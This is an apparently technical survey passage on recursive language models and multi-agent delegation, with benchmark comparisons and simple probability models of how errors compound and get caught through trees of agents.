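The two teams' results differ in direction in every row except the OOLONG ones. CodeQA and OOLONG have only 50 tasks each, so one task is worth two points, and most of these differences could be noise. On OOLONG, calls to a model raised the score in all four comparisons, by 2.5 to 20 points. This makes sense because code can find a file or a name but cannot tell whether a question is about an entity. Zhang and colleagues saw the depth-0 version fall back on keywords.

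Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that recursion is not the main source of a recursive language model's performance. For example, with Qwen3-Coder on CodeQA, they attribute a rise from 20.0 to 53.8 to the code environment alone and only six more points to recursion. Their conclusion is reasonable for the search tasks, although the 20.0 score includes inputs too long for the model to read.

Their second argument is weaker. Their harness, SRLM, makes eight independent runs and takes the most common answer. It also uses the model's stated confidence and the length of its working, but by the paper's definitions these can only break ties. Without any recursion, SRLM scored 74.1 on CodeQA with GPT-5, against 59.5 for a recursive RLM. But they compared the two at equal elapsed time, with SRLM's eight runs in parallel, so SRLM used far more computation. With eight runs each, SRLM does better with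 recursion than without it in four of the six comparisons. Recursion adds 5.9 to 9.6 points on every task with Qwen3-Coder, and 4.8 points on OOLONG with GPT-5.

The strongest case for code comes from Duke University. Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors*, put the text into ordinary files and gave the task to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on GPT-5 without recursion. They reran the RLM on the same samples of up to 200 questions:

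| | GPT-5, reading the text directly | RLM | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oolong-Synthetic | 59.2 | 64.4 | 71.8 |
| Oolong-Real | 22.5 | 23.1 | 33.7 |
| LongBench-v2 | 61.0 | 54.0 | 61.5 |
| Natural Questions | 27.0 | 55.3 | 56.0 |

The OOLONG task above is one part of the full Oolong-Synthetic benchmark, and Oolong-Real contains the Dungeons & Dragons transcripts on which Gandhi and colleagues trained. For texts longer than 200,000 tokens, GPT-5 read overlapping sections and then combined its answers. The Natural Questions corpus is far too large for that, so GPT-5 was given only a random sample.

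Cao and colleagues attribute Codex's success to familiarity with files and terminal commands. If they are right, familiarity also affects the comparison between code and recursion. Developers train coding agents on this kind of work, whereas the RLM's interpreter and commands were probably new to GPT-5.

Codex also did well partly by using shortcuts instead of reading the text. One question asked which user had written the most contradictory sentence pairs, out of 1,772 in total. The agent wrote a program that looked for words such as "no", "not" and "never", checked the output, and added more patterns. This works often enough to earn points, but calling a model on each pair would be more direct and wouldn't depend on contradictions containing particular words.

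Rough keyword rules should do worst on OOLONG-Pairs. OpenCode, another coding agent, scored 4.8 there with GPT-5 even when it had the text in a file, while the depth-1 RLM scored 58.0. The RLM without recursion scored 43.9, so recursion explains only about 14 points of the 53-point gap. The rest may come from how easily an RLM can build a long list in a variable and return it.

### A second level of recursion

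The agents of Gandhi and colleagues, trained to delegate, made good use of many levels in the crafting game. Wang's *Think, But Don't Overthink* reaches the opposite conclusion about untrained models. Wang ran two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, alone and in the RLM harness at depths 1 and 2:

| | Model alone | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
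| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, finding one phrase | 100 | 85 | 70 |
| Kimi K2, finding one phrase | 100 | 90 | 90 |

Wang concludes that one level of recursion enables complex reasoning and that a second level makes models overthink. The first claim depends entirely on DeepSeek's score of zero. According to an appendix, the model had found the answers but wrote long explanations instead of using the required format, so much of its rise to 42.1 may reflect better formatting. Kimi K2, which had no such trouble, lost 27 points in the harness. The OOLONG lists in this experiment had at most about 65,000 tokens, so both models could have read them directly. Kimi K2's loss is consistent with what Alizadeh and colleagues found for shorter texts.

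The evidence against a second level is thin too. Each score comes from one run of 20 questions. DeepSeek's drop from 85 to 70 at depth 2 means 14 correct answers instead of 17, and the drops on OOLONG amount to one or two questions, so the results don't establish that depth 2 is worse than depth 1. It is fairly clear that the harness can make a model worse at a simple search, because DeepSeek got 20 answers right alone and 14 at depth 2, a fall that would happen by chance only about once in fifty times. Wang did not run a version with code but no model calls, so the results can't separate the effect of recursion from that of the rest of the harness.

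The RLM paper's own results at depths 2 and 3 are more useful for finding out when depth helps, and they show that the type of task matters. Going from depth 1 to depth 2 in the same harness raised Qwen3-Coder's score on BrowseComp-Plus from 44.7 to 68.0, which is too large a rise to be luck with 150 questions, but lowered its score on OOLONG from 48.0 to 26.0. A research question like those in BrowseComp-Plus can lead to further questions that need research of their own. The quiz questions in OOLONG only need labelling, so a child call that divides a batch of them again gains nothing and may make a mistake.

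This also reduces the conflict with the results from trained agents. Those agents succeeded at great depth in crafting, where the recipes themselves have many levels. On the long transcripts of Oolong-Real, Gandhi and colleagues allowed at most two levels of delegation in both training and testing, so their results don't show that many levels help with long texts.

The model's skill also matters. On OOLONG, a second level of recursion barely changed GPT-5's score (56.0 to 56.5) but lowered Qwen3-Coder's by 22 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to syntax errors, which were much more common in Qwen3-Coder's code. At depth 2 the children also write code, so there are more chances for such errors. But syntax errors cannot be the whole explanation, because the same model gained so much on BrowseComp-Plus. Averaged over the four tasks, Qwen3-Coder's score hardly changes with depth,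 from 43.2 without recursion to 41.5 at depth 3.

GPT-5, by contrast, improved with each level of recursion on OOLONG-Pairs, from 43.9 without recursion to 76.0 at depth 3. The task has only 20 queries, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that a strong enough model can benefit from deeper recursion without training in this harness, whatever its general training included.

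Some of the trouble comes from the harness. Zhang and colleagues wrote their prompt for GPT-5. With the same prompt, Qwen3-Coder made thousands of calls on basic tasks until they added a warning. Kimi K2 wraps its reasoning in special tags that the RLM program could not parse, so every run failed until Wang changed the program. Comparing recursion depths with an unfamiliar model can easily end up testing whether the model follows the harness's conventions.

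### A little training

Training can teach those conventions. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,250 runs in which Qwen3-Coder acted as an RLM on questions about long documents. They threw out runs that scored zero or ended after one turn, which left 1,072. In these transcripts, 16% of turns misused the command for giving a final answer and 13% misused the one for returning a variable. They corrected such mistakes with a program, then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, to imitate the root model's turns.

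The trained model, RLM-Qwen3-8B, scored a median of 28.3% higher across the four main tasks than the same model without the training, run in the same harness. The training questions came from a different collection, so the model had learned something general about running the harness. The models it called needed no special training, since at depth 1 they only answer ordinary requests. The experiment doesn't show whether training by imitation would also make deeper recursion work.

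In a further experiment, the researchers limited training to texts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens with two relevant passages. They used reinforcement learning, at depth 1, to train a model with 4 billion parameters to find and reproduce those passages. They then tested it on texts of 512,000 to a million tokens with eight relevant passages, and report that the skill carried over. Like the later RLM work on short and long versions of the same task, this is evidence of transfer to longer inputs, but the test added no levels of delegation.

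### A full agent at every node

An RLM's children at depth 1 have no tools. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, Lumer and colleagues at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers (2026) try children that are complete agents, with files, a terminal and web search. In their harness, RAH, the parent writes a script that starts one child for each entry or group of entries in a document and runs the children in parallel. The children can start their own children, up to three levels by default.

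RAH with GPT-5 scored 81.36% on 199 questions from Oolong-Synthetic, while Codex with the same model scored 71.75%. Lumer and colleagues attribute the whole 9.6-point gain to the harness and give a range of 4.2 to 14.8 points for it.

That margin is too narrow because Lumer and colleagues took the Codex score from Cao and colleagues instead of rerunning Codex, and treated it as exact. If that score has its own sampling error and the two samples are independent, the margin is closer to 1 to 18 points. The samples may not match, since Cao and colleagues give an average length of 536,000 tokens and Lumer and colleagues give 629,000. RAH also passes each answer through a separate GPT-5 call to put it in the required format. Wang's zero for DeepSeek shows how much formatting alone can matter under this kind of scoring.

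The scores by length are more informative. These are simple averages over the length groups in the paper:

| Document length | RAH with GPT-5 | RAH with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1K to 64K tokens | 93% | 94% |
| 131K to 4M tokens | 66% | 85% |

With GPT-5, RAH loses more than a quarter of its score on long documents, even though each child can work on a small piece. It does much better on them with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which suggests that part of the loss comes from how well the model runs the harness. Lumer and colleagues state that RAH beats Codex with both models at most lengths, including 4 million tokens. However, RAH with GPT-5 scored 66.7% at 4 million tokens, which is below the overall Codex average they use as the comparison for every length. Because they use that single average, the figures don't show whether RAH's advantage lies in long documents or short ones.

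It is also unclear how much recursion took place, because the paper doesn't report how deep the trees went or test other depth limits. It states in one place that the parent wrote a script to start children in every run, and in another that the parent sometimes answered directly. Lumer and colleagues say RAH outperformed RLMs because an RLM cannot run code, but running code is the main thing an RLM's root does. The real difference at depth 1 is that RAH's children have tools. This is a plausible explanation for the lead, but nobody has isolated its effect, since the paper doesn't test a version of RAH whose children lack tools.

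### Comparisons at equal budgets

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares a single agent with five multi-agent designs, including a debate between two agents and a planner that passes steps to a series of workers. The test questions require several facts in sequence. Both sides get the same maximum number of thinking tokens (tokens spent on reasoning before the final answer), so that a group of agents cannot win simply by doing more work.

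They begin with a theoretical argument. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything a single agent can see, and *M* the messages that agents pass to one another. The messages are made from *C*, so they cannot contain more information about the answer than *C* does:

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A perfect reader with access to *C* could always write the same messages itself and then answer as the group would, so it can never do worse. The child that used up one of its parent's planks is an example of what can go wrong when a message leaves something out.

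Across four models and two sets of questions, the single agent scored an average of 41.8% with a budget of 1,000 tokens, while debate, the best multi-agent design, scored 38.8%. At 10,000 tokens the averages were nearly equal, at 42.6% for the single agent and 42.3% for the best multi-agent design. The multi-agent designs clearly outperformed the single agent only at 100 tokens, a budget too small for useful reasoning.

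Real models do not use their context perfectly, and Tran and Kiela tested what happens when the context gets harder to use. When they replaced 70% of its tokens with random ones, the planner and its workers beat the single agent. When they only added irrelevant sentences, the single agent stayed ahead. This gives some support to the view that dividing the work helps when a single context becomes unreliable, though in these tests it helped only when the context was severely damaged.

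*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares 260 combinations of model, task and design, with tools, prompts and computation held equal. It reports that coordination between agents helps less and less once a single agent is good at the task, and that it tends to hinder tasks that use tools heavily. For agents that serve users directly, *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) argues against a multi-agent design unless there is evidence that it works better.

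These are good reasons to doubt that splitting up a task is useful in itself, but they apply less directly to RLMs. The designs that Tran and Kiela tested are fixed procedures for short questions, without recursion or tools. Their theorem also assumes that the single agent can see all of *C*, which is impossible when the text is longer than its context window.

OOLONG-Pairs provides the closest thing to an equal-budget result in favour of recursion. With GPT-5, the depth-1 RLM cost an average of $0.33 per query and scored 58.0, while the version without recursion cost $0.69 and scored 43.9. Extra spending therefore doesn't explain the gain, but the recursive version may still have used more tokens because its recursive calls went to the cheaper GPT-5-mini.

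## How errors grow through a tree of agents

Delegation multiplies the places where errors can occur. If every instance in a large execution tree has to be right and none of their work is checked, even a reliable model will usually fail. If parents catch most of their children's mistakes and try again, the failure rate can stay almost flat as the tree gets deeper. A real agent's failure rate depends mostly on how many mistakes a parent can detect and on whether a second attempt repeats them.

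### Trees without checks

Suppose that a tree has *N* instances, that each does its own part correctly with probability *p*, that mistakes are independent, and that any single mistake spoils the result. The tree then succeeds with probability *p*^*N*. A binary tree with six levels of delegation has 127 instances, so at *p* = 0.99 it succeeds about 28% of the time. A seventh level raises the number of instances to 255 and lowers the success rate to about 8%. For a tree of 127 instances to succeed 90% of the time, no more than about one instance in 1,200 can make a mistake.

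Errors compound in the same way for a single agent that has to get 127 steps right, so this isn't an argument against recursion as such. A recursive agent does better only if its steps are more reliable or its mistakes are easier to repair.

For some tasks, the formula also overestimates how often errors make the final answer wrong. For example, one wrong label among several thousand quiz questions rarely changes which type of question is the most common.

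### Checks and retries

Now suppose that a parent detects a share *c* of its children's failures and retries a failed child once. If a child fails with probability *q*, its failure can survive in two ways. The parent may miss it, with probability *q*(1 − *c*), or the parent may notice it and the second attempt may fail too, with probability *cq*². The child's failure rate after checking is therefore

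*q*(1 − *c*) + *cq*².

While *q* is small, the second term hardly matters. A parent with *b* children and an error rate *e* of its own then fails with probability roughly *e* + *b*(1 − *c*)*q*. Each level multiplies the failure rate of the level below by *b*(1 − *c*) and adds *e*. The failure rate settles near *e* / (1 − *b*(1 − *c*)) if *b*(1 − *c*) is below 1, and keeps growing with depth if it is above 1.

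The table shows the root's failure rate for two children per parent and an own error of 1%, using the full formula:

| Levels of delegation | No checks | Parent detects 40% | Parent detects 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 7% | 4% | 1.3% |
| 6 | 72% | 13% | 1.3% |
| 12 | 100% | 65% | 1.3% |

At 90% detection, *b*(1 − *c*) is 0.2, and failure settles near 1.3%. At 40% it is 1.2, and checking only delays the collapse.

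Parents with more children have to detect a larger share of failures, because *c* has to exceed 1 − 1/*b*. If a tree split its work 22 ways at every level, as the root did on Gandhi and colleagues' longest game transcripts, parents would have to detect more than 95% of failures.

These numbers are illustrative and depend heavily on their assumptions. The weakest assumption is that a second attempt is independent of the first. A retried child is the same model with the same instructions, so whatever caused the first failure may well cause another. If a child that has failed once fails again half the time, the multiplier in the 90% column rises from 0.2 to 1.1, and failure grows with depth instead of shrinking. The parent usually runs on the same model too, so it may accept the child's mistake for the same reason the child made it.

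False alarms also cause failures, because a retry can replace a right answer with a wrong one. With two children per parent and 90% detection of errors, the failure rate would start to grow with depth once parents rejected about 40% of correct answers. If leaves fail more than about 55% of the time, the failure rate in this model also approaches 100% as depth increases, even with 90% detection, because most retries fail too.

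Finally, no agent checks the root. Suppose it misreads the sign recipe and asks a child for three dark oak planks instead of six. The child delivers three, and every check passes even though the plan is wrong. In the crafting game, the error shows up when the root tries to make the sign, but a research task may have no step that reveals it.

Some recent systems try to diagnose a failure before they retry. *QED* (2026) describes a system that writes mathematical proofs and distinguishes mistakes in the plan from mistakes in carrying it out. If the plan looks sound, a prover writes the proof again. Otherwise the system revises the plan or starts a new decomposition. One example setting allows three proof attempts per plan revision, two revisions per decomposition and three decompositions, for a total of 18 attempts. *Meta-Agent* (2026) describes a verifier that checks each agent's output before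 passing it on, and a procedure for telling an agent's own errors from those it inherited. Both designs depend on a correct diagnosis, since a system that mistakes a bad plan for a bad proof will waste its retries.

### Do steps get less reliable as the task goes on?

The formula *p*^*N* assumes that *p* stays the same throughout. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this for single agents. They start from the same formula, turned round. With accuracy *p* per step, a model completes a task of

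*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

steps with probability *s*. At 99% accuracy, it has an even chance of getting through 69 steps. At 99.9% it gets through 693, so a gain in accuracy that looks tiny on a short test can make the feasible task ten times longer.

Their experiment requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number to each of several five-letter words. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but by turn 15 even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in the main test, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. The models performed almost perfectly when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of numbers. Combining these steps while keeping track of the total caused most of the errors.

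Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect when the history was correct, so length alone no longer reduced their accuracy much. But they made more mistakes as the share of wrong answers in the history increased, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to produce the likeliest continuation will tend to follow a text full of errors with more errors.

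Recursion looks like a natural remedy, since a child starts without its parent's history. A simpler version of the same idea, showing Gemma3-12B only its most recent turns, helped the model keep going for longer. However, this task suits such trimming unusually well, because the latest total is the only past information it requires. If that total is wrong, the error remains after trimming, but the evidence of where it came from is gone.

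Self-conditioning may also matter less for current models. Qwen3 models that think before answering were just as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong. They worked out each turn afresh, without referring to those answers in their reasoning. A related test measured the largest number of additions a model could complete in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. If mistakes are independent, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one mistake per 10,000 additions. These are 2025 models, so the limit is probably higher now.

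It is less clear whether thinking also protects agents in messier tasks. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated agent failures on three benchmarks with more realistic tasks, and judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. They made these estimates by hand, and an agent may repeat a bad search because it has no better idea rather than because of self-conditioning.

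### A million steps without an error

The most striking demonstration of error correction comes from Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their task is the Towers of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, gives every move to a new instance of a small model, GPT-4.1-mini:

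1. A program sends the instance a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks.
2. The instance replies with the next move and the position after it.
3. The program discards the reply if it is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens.
4. The program keeps asking new instances the same question until one reply is three votes ahead of every other.
5. The winning position becomes the starting point for the next move.

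If each vote is right with probability *p*, votes are independent, and all the wrong votes go to one rival answer, then waiting for a lead of *k* votes gives the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*).

Without voting, an error rate of 1 in 1,000, about the model's rate on short replies, would produce around a thousand mistakes over the whole puzzle. At that rate, this formula gives a 35% chance of a perfect run with a lead of two votes and a 99.9% chance with a lead of three. The actual run used a lead of three and contained no mistakes.

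The lead needed for a fixed chance of success grows with the logarithm of the number of steps *s*, so the total compute grows as *s* ln *s*. A task with a million steps needs a lead about twice as large as one with a thousand.

The saving depends on splitting the task finely, because voting requires replies to match, and long replies rarely match if each step can go wrong. With a 1% error rate per step and a target of 95%, the cost formula implies that giving each instance 100 moves instead of one about doubles the total cost, and giving it 1,000 raises the cost about 17,000-fold. This favours small sub-tasks when someone knows how to define them.

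In this experiment, the prompt supplied a strategy that reduces the puzzle to a rule: if the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Meyerson and colleagues state that they set out to test execution, not planning. Execution was also a chain of a million leaves controlled by a program, not a tree. Adding steps to a task need not make each step less reliable. The error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks increased, so longer puzzles were harder only because they had more moves.

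Errors were not fully independent, even in a task this uniform. Without strict filtering, the first two votes were both wrong on far more steps than would be expected by chance. Discarding long and badly formatted replies removed many of these cases, because replies tend to run long when the model's reasoning has gone wrong. Move 10,241 still took 18 rounds of voting. In the wrong replies that the paper prints for this move, the model reads the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end and treats disk 14, at the bottom, as the top disk. Errors that the input itself causes will recur across votes.

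Voting amplifies whichever answer is most common, so it lowers accuracy when that answer is wrong. If only 40% of votes are right and the rest agree on one wrong answer, voting until one answer leads by three votes lowers the success rate to 23%. *LEAD* (2026) reports this limit in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces have to swap places. The model o4-mini voted 32 times on each step. It did about as well when it had to choose and execute a move as when it only had to execute a given one, so execution set the limit. Voting could not correct steps that the model could not perform reliably, which is the same problem as harder leaves.

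Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped little in their running-total task, which seems to contradict MAKER. A likely reason is that their votes were all based on the same growing history, so an earlier mistake influenced every vote, whereas each vote in MAKER is based only on the current position. The models also couldn't do the harder version of the task, with two words per turn, when they answered without thinking, and voting can't help a model that is usually wrong.

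Meyerson and colleagues tested recursion in a preliminary experiment on multiplication. Some instances of the model propose ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and a rule for combining the answers, and other instances vote on the proposals. The procedure repeats on each part, down to a fixed depth of five, and further votes decide the answers on the way back up. With enough votes, GPT-4.1-mini solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. Because the model found the splits itself, this experiment is the closer analogue of a recursive agent. But multiplication is an easy case for decomposition, since the model's training data surely included long multiplication.

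*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, a theoretical paper discussed below, explains why repetition matters. John von Neumann and later theorists showed that a circuit of unreliable parts can compute reliably because several gates carry copies of the same signal. The children in an execution tree do different jobs, so the tree has no spare copies unless the harness creates them. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) applies the related theory of error-correcting codes to agents and finds that MAKER fits its general pattern. But the paper's model covers only missing answers, known as erasures. It excludes debates between agents because their messages can be persuasive and wrong, and the result a child returns to its parent can be too.

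### How mistakes spread between agents

Meyerson and colleagues chose a task in which one program controls every exchange, whereas *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, by Kim and colleagues, tests agents that pass work among themselves on tasks such as web browsing, office work and software repair. It compares a single agent with four multi-agent designs. In the independent design, several agents work alone and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised design, an orchestrator assigns work and reviews it. In the decentralised design, agents debate with one another, and the hybrid design combines an orchestrator with some debate.

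People often cite this study for the finding that independent agents amplify errors 17.2-fold and centralised ones only 4.4-fold. These figures are easy to misread. They estimate, from the tokens in the logs, how much extra work coordination failures cause. They don't compare how often tasks fail. The last row of this table makes that comparison, using the study's average success rates:

| | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
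|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported error amplification | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Average success | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Failed tasks, relative to single agent | 1.00 | 1.18 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

Kim and colleagues themselves put the ratio of failed tasks at about 1.1 to 1.3. By either estimate, the independent design fails somewhat more often than a single agent, and the other designs do about as well as one. The amplification figure did not significantly predict success once the analysis included the other measurements.

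*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that if agents make mistakes independently and any undetected mistake spoils the result, *n* unchecked agents can raise the chance of failure by at most a factor of *n*. It compares this bound with the figures of 17.2 and 4.4. But Kim and colleagues never used more than nine agents, so 17.2 exceeds the bound and cannot be a ratio of failure rates.

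The study supports the claim that review helps. Designs in which agents check one another made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while independent agents made 4.6% more. The centralised design was especially good at avoiding the omission of established facts, with an omission rate of 8.3% compared with 16% to 25% for the single agent. Coordination also introduced new mistakes, such as misunderstood messages, at rates from 1.8% in the centralised design to 12.4% in the hybrid. On average, checking did little more than offset the problems that coordination caused.

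The averages hide large differences between tasks. In financial analysis, where agents can study separate sources side by side, the centralised design raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%. On PlanCraft, a planning benchmark based on Minecraft crafting, it lowered success from 56.8% to 28.2%, and the independent design reached 17.0%. The PlanCraft result appears to contradict what Gandhi and colleagues found in their own crafting game, but a typical PlanCraft item in the logs takes only three actions, which the agents divided among a recipe researcher, an inventory checker and a crafter. The models also had no training in delegation, and their token budget was fixed. Each handover therefore added a risk of error, and the history was too short for delegation to help by trimming it.

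The calculations so far cover errors that travel up the tree, but errors can also travel down. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tests this by planting a false statement in the first agent's instructions and counting how many other agents adopt it. In chains, the error passed from one agent to the next. In the paper's model, a single error spreads rapidly above a threshold much like the one for *b*(1 − *c*). A fresh context does not protect a child from a false premise in its parent's goal, because the child has little else to go on, and all the children may receive the same premise.

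This is one reason why errors in different instances are not independent. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) confirms the dependence in recorded runs. Predictions of whether an agent would make a mistake improved when they accounted for whether the agents before it had been right. In systems where agents work in sequence, following that risk over several steps added only 0.03 to a score that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect predictions. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) measures how each agent responds to errors in its input and combines these measurements to predict how strongly a whole system will spread errors. This works for ranking systems against each other, but a ranking doesn't show whether a given tree is above or below the threshold.

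### When a fresh context dampens errors and when it hides them

When a child agent returns, its parent keeps only the answer, not the working that led to it. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (Rong He, 2026) bases a mathematical argument for delegation on this fact. Only the root's context lasts for the whole run, so anything false that enters it can do harm until the run ends.

Suppose a task needs 100 findings, and each item the root agent reads, whether a finding or a summary, has a 2% chance of being false. If the root works alone, it reads all 100 findings, and the chance that its context contains no errors is 0.98^100, or 13%. If ten children each collect ten findings and summarise them, the root reads only ten summaries, and the chance is 0.98^10, or 82%.

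The drawback of delegation is that summaries leave things out. Rong He estimates from logs of existing systems that each extra level loses about 46% of the findings that would otherwise reach the root. Balancing this loss against the benefit of delegation gives an optimum of one or two levels for tasks of ordinary size. The 46% figure is rough because it comes mostly from how often a research agent mentioned a search result in its next turn, so a result that the agent rightly ignored counts as lost. Rong He did not run any trees to test the predicted optimum.

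The gain from 13% to 82% has a more basic problem. The formula gives a summary of ten findings the same 2% chance of being false as a single finding, which is right only if the child removes nearly all the errors before it reports. If the child passes on all ten findings unchanged, 18% of summaries contain an error, and the chance of an error-free root is 13% again. A fresh context by itself removes false starts and muddled reasoning, but not false answers.

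Whether a fresh context dampens an error therefore depends on what the child returns and whether the parent can test it. At best, the child corrects its own mistake and the parent never reads about it. The parent is also fairly safe if it can check the answer without seeing the child's working. For example, it can run a program against tests, or check the inventory for the eight planks a child claims to have made.

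Errors are harder to correct when a wrong answer looks just like a right one. Suppose a child agent has to name the last ruler of a Southeast Asian state, finds two candidates, and returns one without mentioning the other. If the legend about that ruler later fails to fit the question, a single agent that had done the whole search itself could go back and try the other candidate, but the parent has only one name and no sign that there was another.

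So isolation can reduce the number of mistakes and still make a deep tree less reliable. With two children per parent again, if each instance makes its own mistake 2% of the time and parents detect 90% of failures, the failure rate settles near 2.6%. If fresh contexts halve the error rate to 1%, but parents that can't see the working detect only 40% of failures, the tree fails 13% of the time after six levels. Lyu and colleagues train agents to write success criteria for their children, which is one attempt to raise detection while keeping contexts short.

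This may partly explain why deep delegation has worked so well in crafting, where the game rejects impossible actions and parent agents can check the shared inventory. An agent equally good at splitting tasks and briefing subagents might do much worse at the same depth if it got back only text.

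## What is lost between parent and child: studies of failed runs

When a parent delegates a task, its instruction or the child's answer can leave out something important. The parent may omit a constraint, for example by asking for a stick without mentioning that it needs all the planks. The child may leave out something the parent turns out to need, for example by naming only one of two possible rulers.

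Controlled experiments show that such omissions can spoil the result even when every agent does its own part correctly. How often this happens in recursive agents is much less clear, because most studies of failed runs look at teams of agents that communicate as equals. Omissions probably do the most damage when the results of sub-tasks have to fit together, as with two edits to the same program. There is little evidence on what the obvious remedy, giving every child more context, does by itself, and one company reports that its code reviewer works better without the extra context.

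### Two right answers that cannot be combined

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give a simple example. A customer has ordered a part that comes with one of two connector types, and someone wants to know whether the right one arrived. One agent has the order and another has the delivery record. Both types are equally common, so each agent correctly reports a 50% chance of a match. A parent that receives only these reports has to guess, although the two records together settle the question. It should have asked each agent for the connector type.

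This is a case of the data-processing inequality, the rule behind Tran and Kiela's argument that messages can't be more informative than the text they come from. In symbols, *I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*), where *Y* is still the right answer, but *C* is now everything the children read and *M* is what they return. The difference between the two sides is the loss, which is how much more a parent that already had the reports could learn about the answer from the children's material. In the connector example, the left side is one bit and the right side is zero, so the reports lose the whole bit.

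Chu and Shen tested whether this penalty occurs with real models. In one task, two agents had to establish whether a product met an order's requirements for connector, capacity and temperature. When the agents sent probabilities and a formula combined them, the team got 44 of 60 cases right with each of three models. When a program instead forwarded the specifications to a final model, that model got all 60 right. The two Qwen models had calculated their probabilities exactly, so the 16 errors with each came from what the agents sent, not from poor reasoning. In another task, Chu and Shen varied the theoretical penalty over nine settings, and the penalty measured with the larger Qwen model stayed within about 0.03 bits of it.

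### When the loss does no harm

The parent can safely leave the rest of the problem out of its instruction if the child's answer depends only on the sub-task's description. The invariance guarantee relies on this condition. The child can safely return its answer without its working if the parent will never need more than the answer. Both conditions hold for add(double(2), square(2)), where the first child needs only double(2) and the parent needs only the 4 it returns. The search for a ruler fails the second condition, because the parent may later need the runner-up.

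Short reports can also be enough when the evidence is uncertain. In a third task from Chu and Shen, three agents assess a machine. Each has a private sensor reading that is right 70% of the time, and all three see the same inspection report. The sensors err independently, so a parent can recover the exact probability of a fault from the three agents' probabilities.

The parent must count the shared inspection only once, though. Suppose the inspection alone makes a fault 80% likely, but all three sensors indicate that the machine is fine. The correct probability of a fault is then 24%. Each child combines the inspection with its own sensor and reports 63%. A parent that treats these reports as three independent pieces of evidence gets 83%. Giving every child the same background can therefore make a parent far too confident in whatever the background suggests.

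The inequality is also weaker evidence about real agents than it seems, because real models don't make full use of a long context. Tran and Kiela acknowledge this, and *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) raises it as an objection to their argument. *PACE* (2026) adds that their conclusion may not hold when a task requires separate contexts or parallel tools. For example, a child that searches the web can find evidence its parent never had. But the inequality still applies to that child's report, which can't contain more information about the answer than what the child read.

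### Asking for the right thing

What a child should report depends on what its parent wants, so a vague instruction also leads to a poor answer. Chu and Shen tested this with a repair manual. One agent has a table that gives a yes-or-no service decision for each error code, and another agent knows which code the machine displays. If the first agent doesn't know the code, it has to send the whole table, which takes 64 bits for 64 codes. If it learns the code first, the exchange takes seven bits, six for the code and one for the reply.

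With messages limited to 64 tokens, both Qwen models answered all 100 questions correctly when the second agent asked first by sending the code. They answered 74 correctly when the first agent instead sent as many rows as would fit. Asking first helped because the rows did not all fit in a message. A compact encoding that fit the whole table within the limit did as well.

A complete message can still be hard to use. A compact table of 1,024 entries fitted into 256 tokens, but the larger Qwen model read the right entry in 22 of 25 cases. It got all 25 right when Chu and Shen allowed it more tokens for reasoning.

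In the same task, agents running on a small Gemma model left out the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges, despite being instructed to include it. The team answered 35 questions correctly. A team that answered the other 18 correctly and guessed the 32 by coin toss would average 34.

Very short messages hurt performance in other settings too. *TeamGym* (2026) describes teams whose members each hold part of the information needed for a decision. It varies the maximum message length from 32 to 256 tokens and reports the largest gains between 32 and 128.

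These experiments don't involve delegation through several levels, but in a deep tree something can be lost at each level. There is little evidence on these repeated losses beyond Rong He's rough estimate from logs.

### What failed transcripts contain

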